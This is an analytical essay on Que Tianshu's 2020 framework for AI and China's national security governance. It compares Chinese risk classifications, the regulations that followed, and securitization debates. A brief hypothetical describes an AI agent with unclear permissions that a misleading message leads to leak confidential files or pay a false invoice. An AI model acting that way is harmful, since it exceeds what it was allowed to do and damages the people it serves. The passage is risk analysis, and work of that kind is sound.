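# Que Tianshu on artificial intelligence and China's national security governance

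## Who is Que Tianshu, and what question do the articles ask?

Que Tianshu (阙天舒) is a Chinese scholar who has written, with Zhang Jiteng and others, on artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. The central text is 人工智能时代背景下的国家安全治理:应用范式、风险识别与路径选择, an article from early 2020 in the Chinese journal 国际安全研究 (*International Security Studies*). The title translates roughly as "National security governance in the age of artificial intelligence: application paradigms, risk identification and choice of paths".

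The subtitle lists the parts of the framework. An application paradigm is a pattern by which a state uses AI in security work. Risk identification means finding and sorting the ways AI could damage national security, and a path is a course of action for gaining the benefits or limiting the risks. National security governance refers to the institutions, laws and methods that a state and those it enlists use to identify and handle threats. In Chinese political writing, "national security" and "governance" have meanings that an English reader would not expect, and the article's question depends on them.

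### Publication and early reception

The article came out in the journal's first issue of 2020. Later that year, a digest of Chinese social-science journals ran a one-paragraph summary that outlines the argument but omits its examples and policy proposals. The digest credits the article to "Que Tianshu and others" and gives no university or post for any of them.

On the same page, the digest's editors put a summary of a related article, *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* ("Artificial intelligence and international relations in the next ten years"), in which Huang Zhong (黄忠, 2019) asked how AI would change the world economy, armed conflict and diplomacy. Huang's article circulated more widely than Que's in at least one respect, because it opened the March 2020 issue of 国际政治 (*International Politics*), a monthly in which Renmin University of China reprints selected articles in full. Que's article is not among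 the other six in that issue, which cover subjects such as missile defence and Japan's Indo-Pacific strategy.

A paragraph in a digest shows that an editor thought the piece worth noticing soon after it appeared, but not that officials or other scholars took up its categories. The field may not have settled on any framework even some years later. Li Yan (李艳, 2024), in *人工智能与国家安全* ("Artificial intelligence and national security"), wrote that practice had moved ahead while frameworks of explanation and analysis with real practical use remained scarce. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, and so was well placed to know which frameworks were in use. But Li was describing the whole literature, and it would be a stretch to read the remark as a verdict on Que.

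### What counts as national security

Xi Jinping set out China's official security doctrine, the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观), in April 2014. It treats security as one system spanning many fields, originally eleven: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. Political security has a special place among them, and in official usage it means above all the security of the Communist Party's rule and of the political system.

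Under this doctrine, AI can become a national security matter even when no soldiers or spies are involved. For example, it can affect economic and social security if automation puts many people out of work, or political security if foreign programs flood social media with rumours. The doctrine also combines traditional security, which mainly concerns military and territorial threats from other states, with non-traditional security, which includes terrorism, epidemics and attacks on computer networks. Que and the co-authors use the same division to describe where AI can help, and add the area where the two overlap.

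If a concept this broad makes nearly everything a matter of security, it is unclear how much control would be enough. Qi Haotian (祁昊天, 2023), who teaches at Peking University, addressed this problem from within the doctrine in *国家安全系统理论刍议* ("A preliminary discussion of a systems theory of national security"). Qi proposed treating national security as a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts adjust to one another, so that no one could predict the behavior of the whole from the parts alone. On this view, a government can err by failing to intervene where disorder is building up, or by pursuing absolute security and damaging the system's ability to adapt.

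Qi's answer is sensible, but a warning against two extremes does not tell an official where to stop between them. Anyone who applies the doctrine to AI faces the same difficulty. The doctrine's breadth helps a scholar connect, for example, lost jobs with unrest and unrest with a rival's propaganda. But it also allows almost any effect of AI to count as a national security risk, so a framework of this kind needs a way to judge which risks matter most.

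### What governance means

In English-language writing on international affairs, "governance" often refers to coordination among governments, companies and other groups when nobody is in overall charge. The Chinese term, 治理 (*zhili*), usually centres on the state, though other actors may take part. *Characteristics and Approaches of National Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* defines national governance as the activities by which the state carries out its functions, such as management and coordination.

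The word "governance" had particular weight when Que's article came out. The Party's Central Committee had made modernising China's "governance system and governance capacity" a goal in 2013, and it devoted a plenary meeting to the subject in October 2019. Scholars were applying the term widely. The digest issue that summarised Que's article also had pieces on the governance of the rural environment and of cities, and on the rebuilding of old villages absorbed by cities.

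*Characteristics and Approaches of National Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* responds to the Central Committee's call for coordinated governance online and offline, made at a later plenary meeting in October 2025. It places national security under national governance, alongside social governance, and treats both as tasks for Party committees and governments at every level. According to the paper, AI changes whom the state governs, who governs, and the methods and steps they use. Its proposed remedies are largely institutional: sorting the objects of governance by grade and type, setting rules for people and machines acting together, and dealing with problems at their source.

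An observer outside the Chinese policy world might doubt whether practice matches this tidy picture. *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* (Zeng, 2020) describes China's use of AI as part of a "broad and incoherent adaptation strategy to governance by digital means". For Zeng, AI is one of a package of digital technologies that an authoritarian regime has adopted for its own purposes, including better public services.

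The two accounts agree that AI had become a tool of government in China, but they disagree about how far anyone had planned this. If Zeng is right about the incoherence, a scheme that treats AI and state security as parts of one structure describes what Chinese policymakers would like to have more than what they had in 2020. It might still be a good proposal for organising security work, but its value would depend on whether ministries and local governments could act on it together.

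### The 2017 plan and the race for AI

In July 2017, China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which is the policy background to the article. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council described AI as a new focus of competition between countries and a means of strengthening national security. It also warned that AI could harm employment, privacy, law and social stability, and called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable.

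The central tension in Que's article was already present in state policy. The government wanted AI quickly, partly for security, but also expected it to create security problems. The plan did not set out in detail how the two were related, which left room for scholars to work this out.

Huang shows how high the stakes seemed. Huang cited a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add about $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, with some $7 trillion going to China and $3.7 trillion to North America. Huang also expected a severe world economic crisis around 2027, close to when China's economy might overtake that of the United States, and thought that the country whose economic institutions made better use of AI would come out ahead. In the meantime, Huang wrote, Washington would try to take the lead in AI as one way of holding China back.

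Much of this rests on a rule of thumb that capitalist crises occur about every ten years, which is weak support for such an exact date. The argument is more useful as evidence of the mood in 2019, when a Chinese specialist in international relations could take for granted that AI was a contest between great powers and that slowing down would be harmful.

### What AI could do around 2020

Que's article appeared almost three years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Chinese writers on security at the time were thinking about "weak AI", systems that can do only one kind of task. *Uncertainties* (2020), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), presents this as the general view among scientists. Huang considered only weak AI, arguing that nothing stronger was likely within ten years, but noted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's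 forecast that machines would match human intelligence in 2029.

Huang sorted the abilities of such systems into four groups. They could perceive, as in recognising speech and images, and predict, for instance, which consumers would respond to an advertisement. They could recommend decisions, such as a route or a price. Combined with other technology, they could also provide a complete solution, and the standard example was the driverless car.

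The main example was AlphaGo, a program from the Google company DeepMind, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the game of Go by four games to one in March 2016. It had learned from the records of human experts and from some 30 million practice games. In October 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil. Huang treated this ability to learn as the defining feature of AI, and so did not count Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by fast calculation. Most computer scientists would call Deep Blue AI, but Huang used the term to mean machine learning.

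Huang thought these successes had a clear limit. Go is a game of complete information with fixed rules, while in war neither side knows what the other has, and there may be no rules at all. Huang concluded that armies would need people and machines working together. The point about information was already doubtful, since programs had beaten professionals in 2017 and 2019 at poker, where players hide their cards. The point about rules is stronger, because poker also has fixed rules.

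The failures that worried people also came from narrow systems. Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abuse and racist remarks within 24 hours of its launch in March 2016. At a hacking contest in 2017, participants got past systems that check faces, voices, fingerprints, irises and handwriting. Drawing on cases like these, Huang warned that attackers may break into or disrupt AI, that companies may misuse it for profit, and that it may fail through its own faults or through bad coordination with the people around it. Huang called AI security a new field of international security and expected its governance to become a new field as well. At that time governments had produced mostly principles. In 2018, for example, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a "common vision" for AI, but not on a concrete scheme.

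ChatGPT changed the examples writers used more than their basic concern. *A Reshaped World?*, translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, presents the views of scholars at China's Huaqiao University after the chatbot's launch. They linked leadership in AI to the global distribution of power through standard-setting, productivity growth and control of information. Huang's article had already emphasized competition and control of information. But the earlier writers had not seen a single system that millions of people could use for thousands of different tasks, and a classification built around separate applications may fit such a system less well.

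### The question in the authors' terms

Huang asked how AI would affect relations among states, while Que and the co-authors focus on the state's own security work. They start from the claim that AI and national security affect each other in a "structural interaction" (结构性互动关系). AI gives the state more effective means of protecting itself. But its use can also go beyond what anyone intended, and once AI is embedded in security work, it can upset the balance of power and change the security situation it was supposed to improve. They call this a technology-security paradox (技术安全悖论). They think its risks are already emerging and that a full assessment of the opportunities and challenges is the key to resolving it.

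The article asks how a state can rely on AI for its security when AI is also a source of insecurity. The face-recognition systems that failed at the hacking contest illustrate the problem. A border service that installs such a system can check travellers faster and more consistently than its officers could, but it also acquires a new weak point. The more the service trusts the system, the more an attacker gains by fooling it.

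Li later divided the subject into two parts. The first, which Li called the "sense of security", is understanding why and how AI affects national security. The second, which Li called "securitization" (安全化), is building the capacity to keep the field of AI secure. Western scholars generally use "securitization" differently, to mean presenting an issue as a threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Que's article tries to cover both of Li's parts, since its subtitle runs from uses and risks to paths of action.

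How hard the question is depends on what "paradox" means. It could mean only that AI, like most powerful technologies, has good and bad uses. A careful assessment would then help a great deal, because a government could keep the good uses and restrict the rest. The authors' remarks about the balance of power suggest a harder problem. If AI makes a state stronger than its rivals, the same gain gives those rivals a reason to respond, and no state can easily remove the danger by giving up the benefit on its own. An assessment would then help a government understand the danger, but reducing it would require restraint from several states.

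## How does the framework say AI helps and endangers national security?

According to the digest's summary of Que's article, AI can help with traditional security, non-traditional security and the overlap between them, but it may also have unintended effects and upset the balance of power. The summary does not describe the individual application paradigms, list classes of risk or rank the dangers by likelihood or severity.

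The outline is hard to test by itself because almost any use of AI in security work falls into one of its three areas. Other Chinese scholars have described mechanisms in more detail. It would be a mistake to attribute their schemes to Que, but most of them worked on similar questions under the same official doctrine, so any classification of this kind will probably face the same difficulties.

### What AI adds to security work

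Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan (2022), in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* ("The logic by which AI affects political security, and the governance of its risks"), say that AI in government is good at picking out what people need from a mass of information, bringing related issues together, simulating the effects of a decision, and tracking the results in real time. In an epidemic, for instance, a health ministry might use it to spot unusual symptoms in hospital records, combine them with travel data, compare possible restrictions, and then follow the number of new cases.

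An October 2025 essay on the Marxism Research Network, a Chinese website for Marxist scholarship, goes further, claiming that AI moves security work from "passive response to proactive prediction". It describes many kinds of sensors monitoring the whole field, machine learning finding patterns and estimating risk, and autonomous systems adjusting the response. As well as responding faster, the state would often act before anyone had done any harm.

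Prediction works badly when the threat is rare. If 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning attacks, a system that flags 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else will flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a real threat. An actual system would probably do worse, since security services have few past attacks to train it on. Zhang and Xu warn of overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it handles new cases badly.

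The problem is much smaller for common events, such as fraud or attempted network break-ins, because examples are plentiful and a false alarm may do little harm. So how much AI helps seems to depend more on how often a threat occurs and how much harm a mistake would do than on whether the threat counts as traditional or non-traditional.

### Three risks to political security

Zhang and Xu sort the dangers by what AI may damage. The first is a state's cyber sovereignty, meaning its power to run its own part of the internet without outside interference. They argue that countries with better technology are tempted to spy on others and meddle in their networks. Their main evidence is PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. PRISM shows that a state may use a technical lead against others, but it was designed to collect communications and is weak evidence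 about AI.

Another risk is that the public may drift away from official ideology. Recommendation systems show users more of what they already like, so someone who prefers entertainment sees less and less political news. Zhang and Xu call the result an "information cocoon" (信息茧房). They add that foreign groups can use the same targeting to spread hostile ideas. The mechanism is plausible, but a reader who does not think the state should keep citizens close to one ideology might regard some of this drift as ordinary disagreement.

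The remaining risk is a loss of support for the political system. Faked videos can smear a candidate, and social bots, which are automated accounts posing as people, can change what the public seems to believe. As evidence, Zhang and Xu cite a 2018 survey by the American company Unisys, in which about 19% of Americans were unwilling to vote in the midterm elections because they feared that outsiders would damage the voting system. That figure measures fear of tampering with the vote, not anything that AI had done.

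In the framework, these dangers have several causes. Biased or false data may distort a system's output. Companies and engineers may build their own preferences into the programs that decide what people see, or give users whatever holds their attention. Citizens and officials may also come to depend on systems they cannot inspect. This dependence resembles Que's technology-security paradox, because a government that relies on an opaque system will find it hard to notice when someone has fed the system false information.

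The classes overlap a good deal. Deepfakes, realistic video or audio made with AI, come up under both sovereignty and the political system, and social bots come up under both ideology and the political system. Zhang and Xu treat political security as the foundation of all other security but do not rank the three risks within it.

Zhang and Xu cite the British scholar David Collingridge, who observed that people cannot foresee a technology's social effects early on, and that by the time the effects appear, the technology is often too deeply embedded to control easily. They thought AI in politics was still far from that point, though some of its problems were already serious. If they were right, a government had time to decide which risks to deal with first, and an unranked list of risks would be of limited help with that decision.

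### The India–Pakistan videos of 2019

The most concrete case in Zhang and Xu is the crisis between India and Pakistan in early 2019. They write that Reuters found 30 deepfake videos about the crisis, most of which showed 2017 street protests in the two countries that someone had processed with AI and passed off as current. They say the videos stirred up nationalists on both sides and made the crisis worse. Zhang and Xu took the passage from a 2022 article by Liu Guozhu in *International Security Studies*, the journal that had published Que's article.

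Hazel Baker, who ran the Reuters team that checks video from the public, gave a different account of the crisis a month later in Digiday's *Reuters created a deepfake video to train its journalists against fake news*. Her team had found about 30 fake videos, none of which she called deepfakes. Most were old clips with new captions, such as footage of jet displays from 2014 that people shared as if it showed a threat of attack. Others were clips of press conferences by Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, altered so that he seemed to be answering different questions.

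The rest of the interview suggests that few were. Reuters had made its own deepfake to train staff because everyday examples were so hard to find, and Baker said, "There's not a slew of deepfakes on my desk." Baker (2019), in *Making a ‘deepfake’*, wrote that her team dealt every day with video that people had mislabelled, edited, staged or stripped of context. Digiday also reports no evidence that the 30 videos made the crisis worse.

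A government that treated the 2019 videos as an AI risk might have spent its money on the wrong tool. Software that looks for artificial faces or voices would have passed the 2014 footage of jets, because it was real. Reuters could catch such clips with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of the same picture.

Liu, Zhang and Xu were wrong about the case, but during the conflict of 2025 someone did use AI to make the kind of false message they expected. A video circulated in which Donald Trump appeared to accuse India of breaking the ceasefire with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) traced it to a 2020 clip that had been altered with AI. The video had more than 344,000 views on Facebook, though views do not show that anyone believed it.

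### Linked risks

In Que's outline, the 2019 videos would seem to belong to the overlap between traditional and non-traditional security, since they combined a military crisis with online rumours. Under the official doctrine, they could also count as political, social or information security. These labels are all reasonable, but they do not explain how a false caption might lead to a military decision.

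Zhang Zhenyuan and Zhang Fuli (2024) make a general objection of this kind in *人工智能发展的系统性风险治理* ("Governing the systemic risks of AI development"). They accept that sorting risks by type has helped scholars define them. But they argue that AI lets risks copy themselves and set off others, and that scholars who each study one type have no common measure for comparing their proposals. They also argue that such work struggles to address public safety and national security together, or domestic and foreign dangers together. They would replace "typed risks" with "node risks" (节点风险), treating each danger as a point in a connected system and examining its connections.

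Drawing the 2019 case as a chain of events would show where to intervene, which a list of types would not. Someone attaches a false caption to an old clip, users share it, a platform recommends it to more users, angry viewers pressure politicians, and a politician misjudges the other side. A fact-checker can break the chain at the first step and a platform at the third, while a direct line between the two governments might help at the last.

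But a diagram of the links does not show how strong they are, and it could make a weak connection look as solid as a strong one. In 2019 the later links were largely guesswork. Types are also more practical than nodes for assigning responsibility, because ministries have separate duties and someone has to be responsible for each danger. The two approaches probably work best together, with types used to assign responsibility and links used to show where one ministry's problem becomes another's.

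### Level and identifiability

Qi Haotian (2025), the Peking University scholar who had earlier proposed a systems view of national security, described risks by their level and identifiability in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"). Level is how much harm a risk could do, and identifiability is how likely people are to recognise it. Testing and audits can often reveal a coding error or a data leak early, while slow social effects, or the effects of interactions between systems, may appear only after long use.

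Qi wanted to explain why countries compete over some uses of AI and cooperate over others. When two governments can both see a danger, they have some basis for trust or at least a shared fear. When they cannot, each is more likely to suspect the other. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of relation:

| Level of risk | Identifiability | Expected relation | Examples in Qi |
|---|---|---|---|
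| High | High | Limited cooperation to prevent accidents | AI and nuclear weapons; data flows between the EU and Japan |
| Low | High | Joint development | Chinese–German digital factories; smart farming |
| High | Low | Racing and confrontation | Autonomous weapons; AI in cyber attack and defence |
| Low | Low | Cautious separation | Electricity use; entertainment |

A risk's classification in this scheme can change. Better tests may reveal a hidden danger and lead rivals who were racing to cooperate, and a new ability may turn a minor risk into a major one. Countries may also disagree about how serious a risk is. Qi observes that China and the EU rate the risks to personal data higher than the United States does, and links this difference to a 2020 ruling in which the EU's top court struck down an agreement on transferring such data to the United States.

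The weak point is identifiability. Qi counts complex military uses and systems that assist decisions among the risks that are hard to identify, yet puts AI in nuclear forces among the easy ones. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden did stress human control over the use of nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. But while everyone can recognise the disaster, the software fault or misreading that might lead to it could be very hard to find in advance. If identifiability can refer to either the disaster or its cause, one can choose whichever fits the way governments already behave, and the scheme explains much less than it seems to.

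The 2019 videos raise the same difficulty. Qi counts a serious deepfake incident as a high risk. Each clip was fairly easy to identify, which would put the case in the first row, where India and Pakistan would be expected to cooperate against such videos. But the clips' effect on public anger was hard to identify, which would put the case in the third row, where the expected outcome is confrontation. The third row seems closer to how two governments would act in the middle of a crisis. These placements are an outside reader's, and Qi might choose differently.

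### Putting risks in order

Of these schemes, Qi's comes closest to a ranking, but it has only two levels, based on severity alone. Qi leaves out probability because it partly overlaps with identifiability. But a data leak and an accidental nuclear missile launch would both be easy to identify, even though leaks are common and accidental launches are very rare. An official deciding where to send inspectors needs to know both how severe a risk is and how likely it is.

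Jia Kun and colleagues (2026) tried to supply this for large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* ("Risk analysis and response strategies of large language models for security governance"). They separate risks that arise inside a model from those that arise when people apply it. They grade each risk as high, medium or low by adapting DREAD, a method from software security that rates a threat by the damage it could do, how many people it would affect, and how easily an attacker could discover, carry out and repeat it.

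A known fault of such scores is that they can rank a catastrophe that is hard to cause no higher than a common nuisance. In the usual version of DREAD, the analyst averages five ratings out of ten, so a threat that rates 10 for damage and 3 for everything else gets 4.4, the same as one that rates 2 for damage and 5 for everything else. Jia and colleagues use a modified version, which may lessen the problem. An explicit score still has an advantage over an unranked list, because a critic can see which rating to dispute.

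One of the co-authors is Fang Binxing, a computer scientist known for helping to build China's internet censorship system. Five years earlier, in *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略* ("AI-enabled cyberspace attacks"), Fang and colleagues (2021) sorted the dangers of AI in cyberspace mainly by whether they affected political, economic, social or defence security. They also separated old threats that AI makes worse from new ones that it creates. The later paper still sorts risks into types, but it adds a way to rank them, which Que's outline lacks.

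### The risks of 2026

Forecasts from around 2020 have held up best on cyberattacks. Fang and colleagues expected attacks that would hide by adapting to their surroundings, work together without human direction and change themselves over time. Chen Kai and colleagues (2026), in *人工智能赋能网络空间安全* ("Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity"), describe attacks that are increasingly well hidden and quick to change, which is close to at least part of that forecast.

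AI models that find flaws in software fit Que's outline well enough, since attacks on computer networks already counted as non-traditional security. They also illustrate the paradox better than most examples from 2020 could, because the same model can help a defender find and repair a flaw or an attacker find and exploit it. In Qi's terms, the model makes the flaw easier to identify but also raises the level of the risk. Who gains depends largely on whether repairs reach users before attacks do, which we can't determine from the type of risk or its place in Qi's table.

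Misuse by terrorists and criminals fits the framework less easily. Non-traditional security already included terrorism, but the digest's summary describes the wider danger in terms of a balance of power, which is mainly a relation between states. A report on the misuse of AI by non-state groups from Tsinghua's CISS (2026), to which Qi contributed a chapter, starts from the fact that advanced models are changing how people acquire technical skills and expert knowledge. If a small group can get help that once required a trained staff, it may become dangerous without any change in the balance between governments.

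AI agents with unclear permissions are the most likely to be missed. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task with many steps by itself, often with access to other systems. Suppose a city government lets an agent read its email, search its records and make payments, but nobody has decided which of these it may do without asking. A misleading message could lead the agent to send confidential files to a stranger or pay a false invoice. A simple misunderstanding could have the same result, with no enemy involved.

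Que's general warning about unintended uses nominally covers such a case. Jia and colleagues come closer to explaining the mechanism, because they trace risk to a model's internal complexity combined with its interactions with the outside world. The idea of nodes also helps, since the agent connects previously separate systems. An official who reviewed the fields of national security one at a time could easily miss the danger, because it comes from the agent's access, whatever field it works in.

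## Which policies does the framework propose, and how have they fared?

The digest's summary of Que's article includes only one recommendation, that the state fully assess the opportunities and dangers of AI. It does not specify who should carry out the assessment, how to do it, or which risk to start with.

The usefulness of an assessment depends largely on those details. If a police force assesses its own face-recognition system, it has an interest in finding that the system works. An outside body would be more independent, but the police might refuse to show it how they use the system.

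A ministry that assesses a system before buying it can still reject it, but has little evidence about how people will use or abuse it. After five years in service, the ministry has plenty of evidence but may no longer have the staff to do the work without the system. So a single assessment, however thorough, would probably not resolve the technology-security paradox. The ministry would have to repeat the assessment and remain able to manage without the system.

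### Remedies with a named actor

Zhang and Xu, who wrote only about political security, did say who should act. Their most detailed advice concerns campaigns to manipulate opinion. The government should expose a false story as soon as it appears, because first impressions tend to stick. Once people begin to judge the story, officials should present facts that reveal selective reporting and double standards. When people are settling on an explanation, the government should compete with hostile media over how to frame events.

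Acting quickly is good advice for a health ministry facing a false rumour about a vaccine. The other advice is harder to distinguish from ordinary propaganda, since a government can call any unwelcome report selective. Zhang and Xu want the government to end up leading public opinion, and a campaign that suppressed a true story would count as a success by that standard.

Zhang and Xu's other remedies apply mainly to companies and users. They want platforms to explain in plain language what data they collect and to let users set their own preferences. They also want regulators to require audits of algorithms, summon offenders and raise penalties. They set no measures of success, so the last column of this table suggests some that a critic might use.

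| Who acts | Instrument | Risk | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government departments | Early rebuttal | Manipulated opinion | Fewer people believe the false story |
| Platforms | Plain notices, control over recommendations | Information cocoons | Users who change the settings see more varied material |
| Government and users | Teaching people how AI can mislead them | Manipulated opinion | People get better at telling false reports from true ones |
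| Regulators and companies | Audits, data checks, penalties | Biased or false output | Error rates fall after an audit |

They offer no real remedy for some of the risks they identify. They fear that foreign companies leave back doors in AI products, but auditing a Chinese video app would not find a back door in imported equipment. They also warn of overfitting, but the cleaner data they recommend would not cure it. Someone has to test the model on cases it has never seen. They say that political power should not overstep its bounds, yet the audits they describe cover only companies, and they assign nobody to audit the government's own systems.

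Several of Zhang and Xu's proposals were already law when the article came out. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which had taken effect nine months earlier, in March 2022, obliged companies to tell users about algorithmic recommendation, give them a way to turn it off, and review the algorithms regularly. So when a Chinese scholar's proposal resembles a Chinese regulation, the scholar may well have followed the regulator.

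Zhu Qichao pays more attention to the state's own systems in *AI Empowerment of National Security*, the 2025 essay in which Zhu promised a move from passive response to prediction. Zhu writes that programs already make some operational decisions themselves, such as blocking a cyberattack. To keep such systems under control, Zhu recommends algorithm review, continuing oversight, explainable AI (methods that show why a system reached a result) and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification).

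Formal verification could be useful for narrow rules. Engineers might prove, for instance, that a program can never cut off a power station's network without an operator's approval. They could not prove that a program correctly picks out dangerous travellers, because nobody can write an exact definition of one. In that case, an explanation of the program's decision might help a border officer, if it matched what the program had actually done.

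Other remedies are too general to test, and an official could agree with them without changing anything. Zhang Zhenyuan and Zhang Fuli, who proposed treating risks as connected nodes, want to combine "system balance" (系统衡平) with guidance by values to make risk governance more resilient. Zhang and Xu call for institutions that steer AI towards good.

### What Chinese regulators have done

In November 2023 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article on dealing with the national security challenges of AI. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary by an American law firm, lists the ministry's concerns, which include data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military security. The first remedy the ministry proposes is better laws and regulations. The list of concerns fits Que's outline, but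 anyone who went through each field of the official security doctrine would produce a similar list.

The closest match in Chinese law to the assessment in Que's summary predates the ministry's article. Interim rules on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, took effect in August 2023. They require a company that offers the public a service able to sway opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

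There is no direct evidence that Que's article influenced them. More than a year before it appeared, regulators had already required a security assessment in a 2018 rule on internet services, using the same words about opinion and mobilisation.

In 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee set out how companies should test their models, listing 31 kinds of risk and giving pass marks. For example, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of 500 or more questions that it ought not to answer, so it could answer 25 of 500 and still meet the standard. It should also refuse no more than 5% of a similar set that it ought to answer. This second mark is sensible, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything.

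These tests mostly concern the text a model produces. A regulator would learn little from them about whether the model could break into a computer network, or what it would do with access to a city's bank account. The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, also from 2024, covers the risk of people losing control of AI, but it is guidance and sets no pass marks.

A larger gap is that the 2023 rules cover only services for the public, not systems that a security agency builds for its own use. Que's paradox is largely about such systems, since it arises when the state relies on AI for its own protection. The agency may have strict internal checks, but outsiders have no good way to find out.

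Labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Companies must put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden marker in the file, and platforms must check uploads for the marker. This should help when people share a video without meaning to deceive, but anyone who wants to deceive can remove the marker or use a foreign tool that doesn't add one. The rules also do not cover genuine footage with a false caption, which was the main trick in the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019.

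China has required ethics review for research since December 2023. Organisations that do sensitive work on AI must set up an ethics committee, and outside experts must review some projects a second time, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. The outside review is probably the more important safeguard, because the committee belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews.

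Most of these checks come early in a system's life. Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* ("Structural features of China's AI governance policy and paths to improve it"), analysed Chinese plans, laws, standards and statements of principle from 2017 to 2024. They found that policy focused on the early stages more than the middle and later ones, and relied much more on binding rules than on softer constraints. They recommend controls at every stage and a central role in governance for the people and organisations that use AI.

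The study ended before the labelling rules, which do apply after someone has made a video or a text. But its finding still matters for AI agents. A company might launch an agent that can only read email, and a customer might later give it the power to make payments. The pre-launch assessment would have examined a much less dangerous system.

Chinese officials have been aware of the problem since at least July 2023, when Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI needed testing throughout its life cycle so that people would keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears advanced AI could cause human extinction. As the title suggests, the institute was looking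 for encouraging statements, so the collection is a poor guide to how common such views are in Beijing.

Later tests would achieve little unless a regulator could withdraw a system already in use. Even then, a hospital or police force could safely shut it down only if it still had another way to do its work.

### Two meanings of securitization

A more basic objection is that AI should not be treated primarily as a security matter. It draws on securitization theory, which scholars associated with Copenhagen developed in the 1990s. They argued that calling something a threat makes exceptional measures possible only if the audience accepts the claim.

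*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) uses securitization theory to study how Chinese officials talk about AI. Zeng argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The focus on mobilisation suits China because a one-party state has fewer ordinary limits to break, which makes "exceptional" measures hard to identify. But official language is better evidence of what Beijing wanted than of why others went along. A city government might have invested in AI for security reasons, or because it wanted growth and central funding.

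If Zeng is right, Que's article might be a small sign that the mobilisation worked, since intellectuals wrote it about a subject the state had made a priority. But security scholars had good reasons of their own to write about AI in 2020.

Security language has drawbacks no matter who uses it. Suppose a program for reading scans makes the same mistake in a dozen hospitals. Officials can warn every other hospital if they treat the failure as a medical accident, but if they treat it as a national security matter, they may keep it secret, and the other hospitals will go on using the program.

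Chinese security writers could cite either of two American recommendations as proof that they had been right all along. In 2021 an American national security commission on AI recommended that Washington use "choke points" to hold back Chinese progress. In 2024 another official body, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work.

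Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examine 25 public statements in the American debate and argue that managing risks serves policy better than identifying threats. A threat suggests an enemy to defeat, while a risk is a harm with some probability, which a government can try to reduce whatever its cause. The AI agent that pays a false invoice by mistake is such a risk. Cyberattacks do have attackers, however, and a government that talked only about probabilities might neglect to deter them.

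This distinction is harder to draw in Chinese because 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese text on 人工智能安全 might be about faulty software, foreign spies or both. The term 安全化 adds to the difficulty. Li uses it to mean building capacity, with an emphasis on designing and controlling the process. An agency that trained inspectors and rehearsed for a system failure would be doing this well.

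But other Chinese scholars use the same term as a criticism. Cai Cuihong and Zhang Luyao (2023), in *系统性困境与方向选择* ("Systemic deadlock and the choice of direction"), name 安全化 as one reason global governance of cyberspace has slowed, along with the formation of rival camps and the fragmentation of rules. They use it in roughly the same sense as Western scholars. Readers have to work out from context which meaning an author intends.

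Li's meaning fits Que's outline better, because the digest's summary ends with an assessment and does not call for exceptional powers. But officials working under a doctrine that puts political security first could still produce the secrecy critics fear, even if no scholar asked for it. A fair test of capacity-building would be whether it makes faults easier to report and correct, so an agency that has more inspectors but publishes fewer failures might be getting worse at its job.

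In May 2025 China's State Council issued a white paper on national security that covers data and AI. Trivium China, a research firm, titled its analysis *New white paper makes AI central to natsec* (2025). If the title is right, Chinese officials are unlikely to stop treating AI as a security matter, and the practical question is what they do about AI on security grounds.

### Cooperation with other states

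National rules cannot deal with the balance-of-power part of Que's paradox, because rivals need some way to reassure each other. According to MIRI, the Chinese government has put forward several international plans: a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, then an action plan and a proposal for a new cooperation organisation in July 2025. The World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai a year later.

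Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's approach to advancing global AI safety governance, and its strategic practice"), defend this effort. They argue that global AI governance is stuck because risks are growing while institutions are missing and ideas are out of date, and that China offers a remedy based on common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security. They say China is carrying this out by building a safety framework at home, speeding up its own AI development, working with other countries, and providing tools and other goods that all can share.

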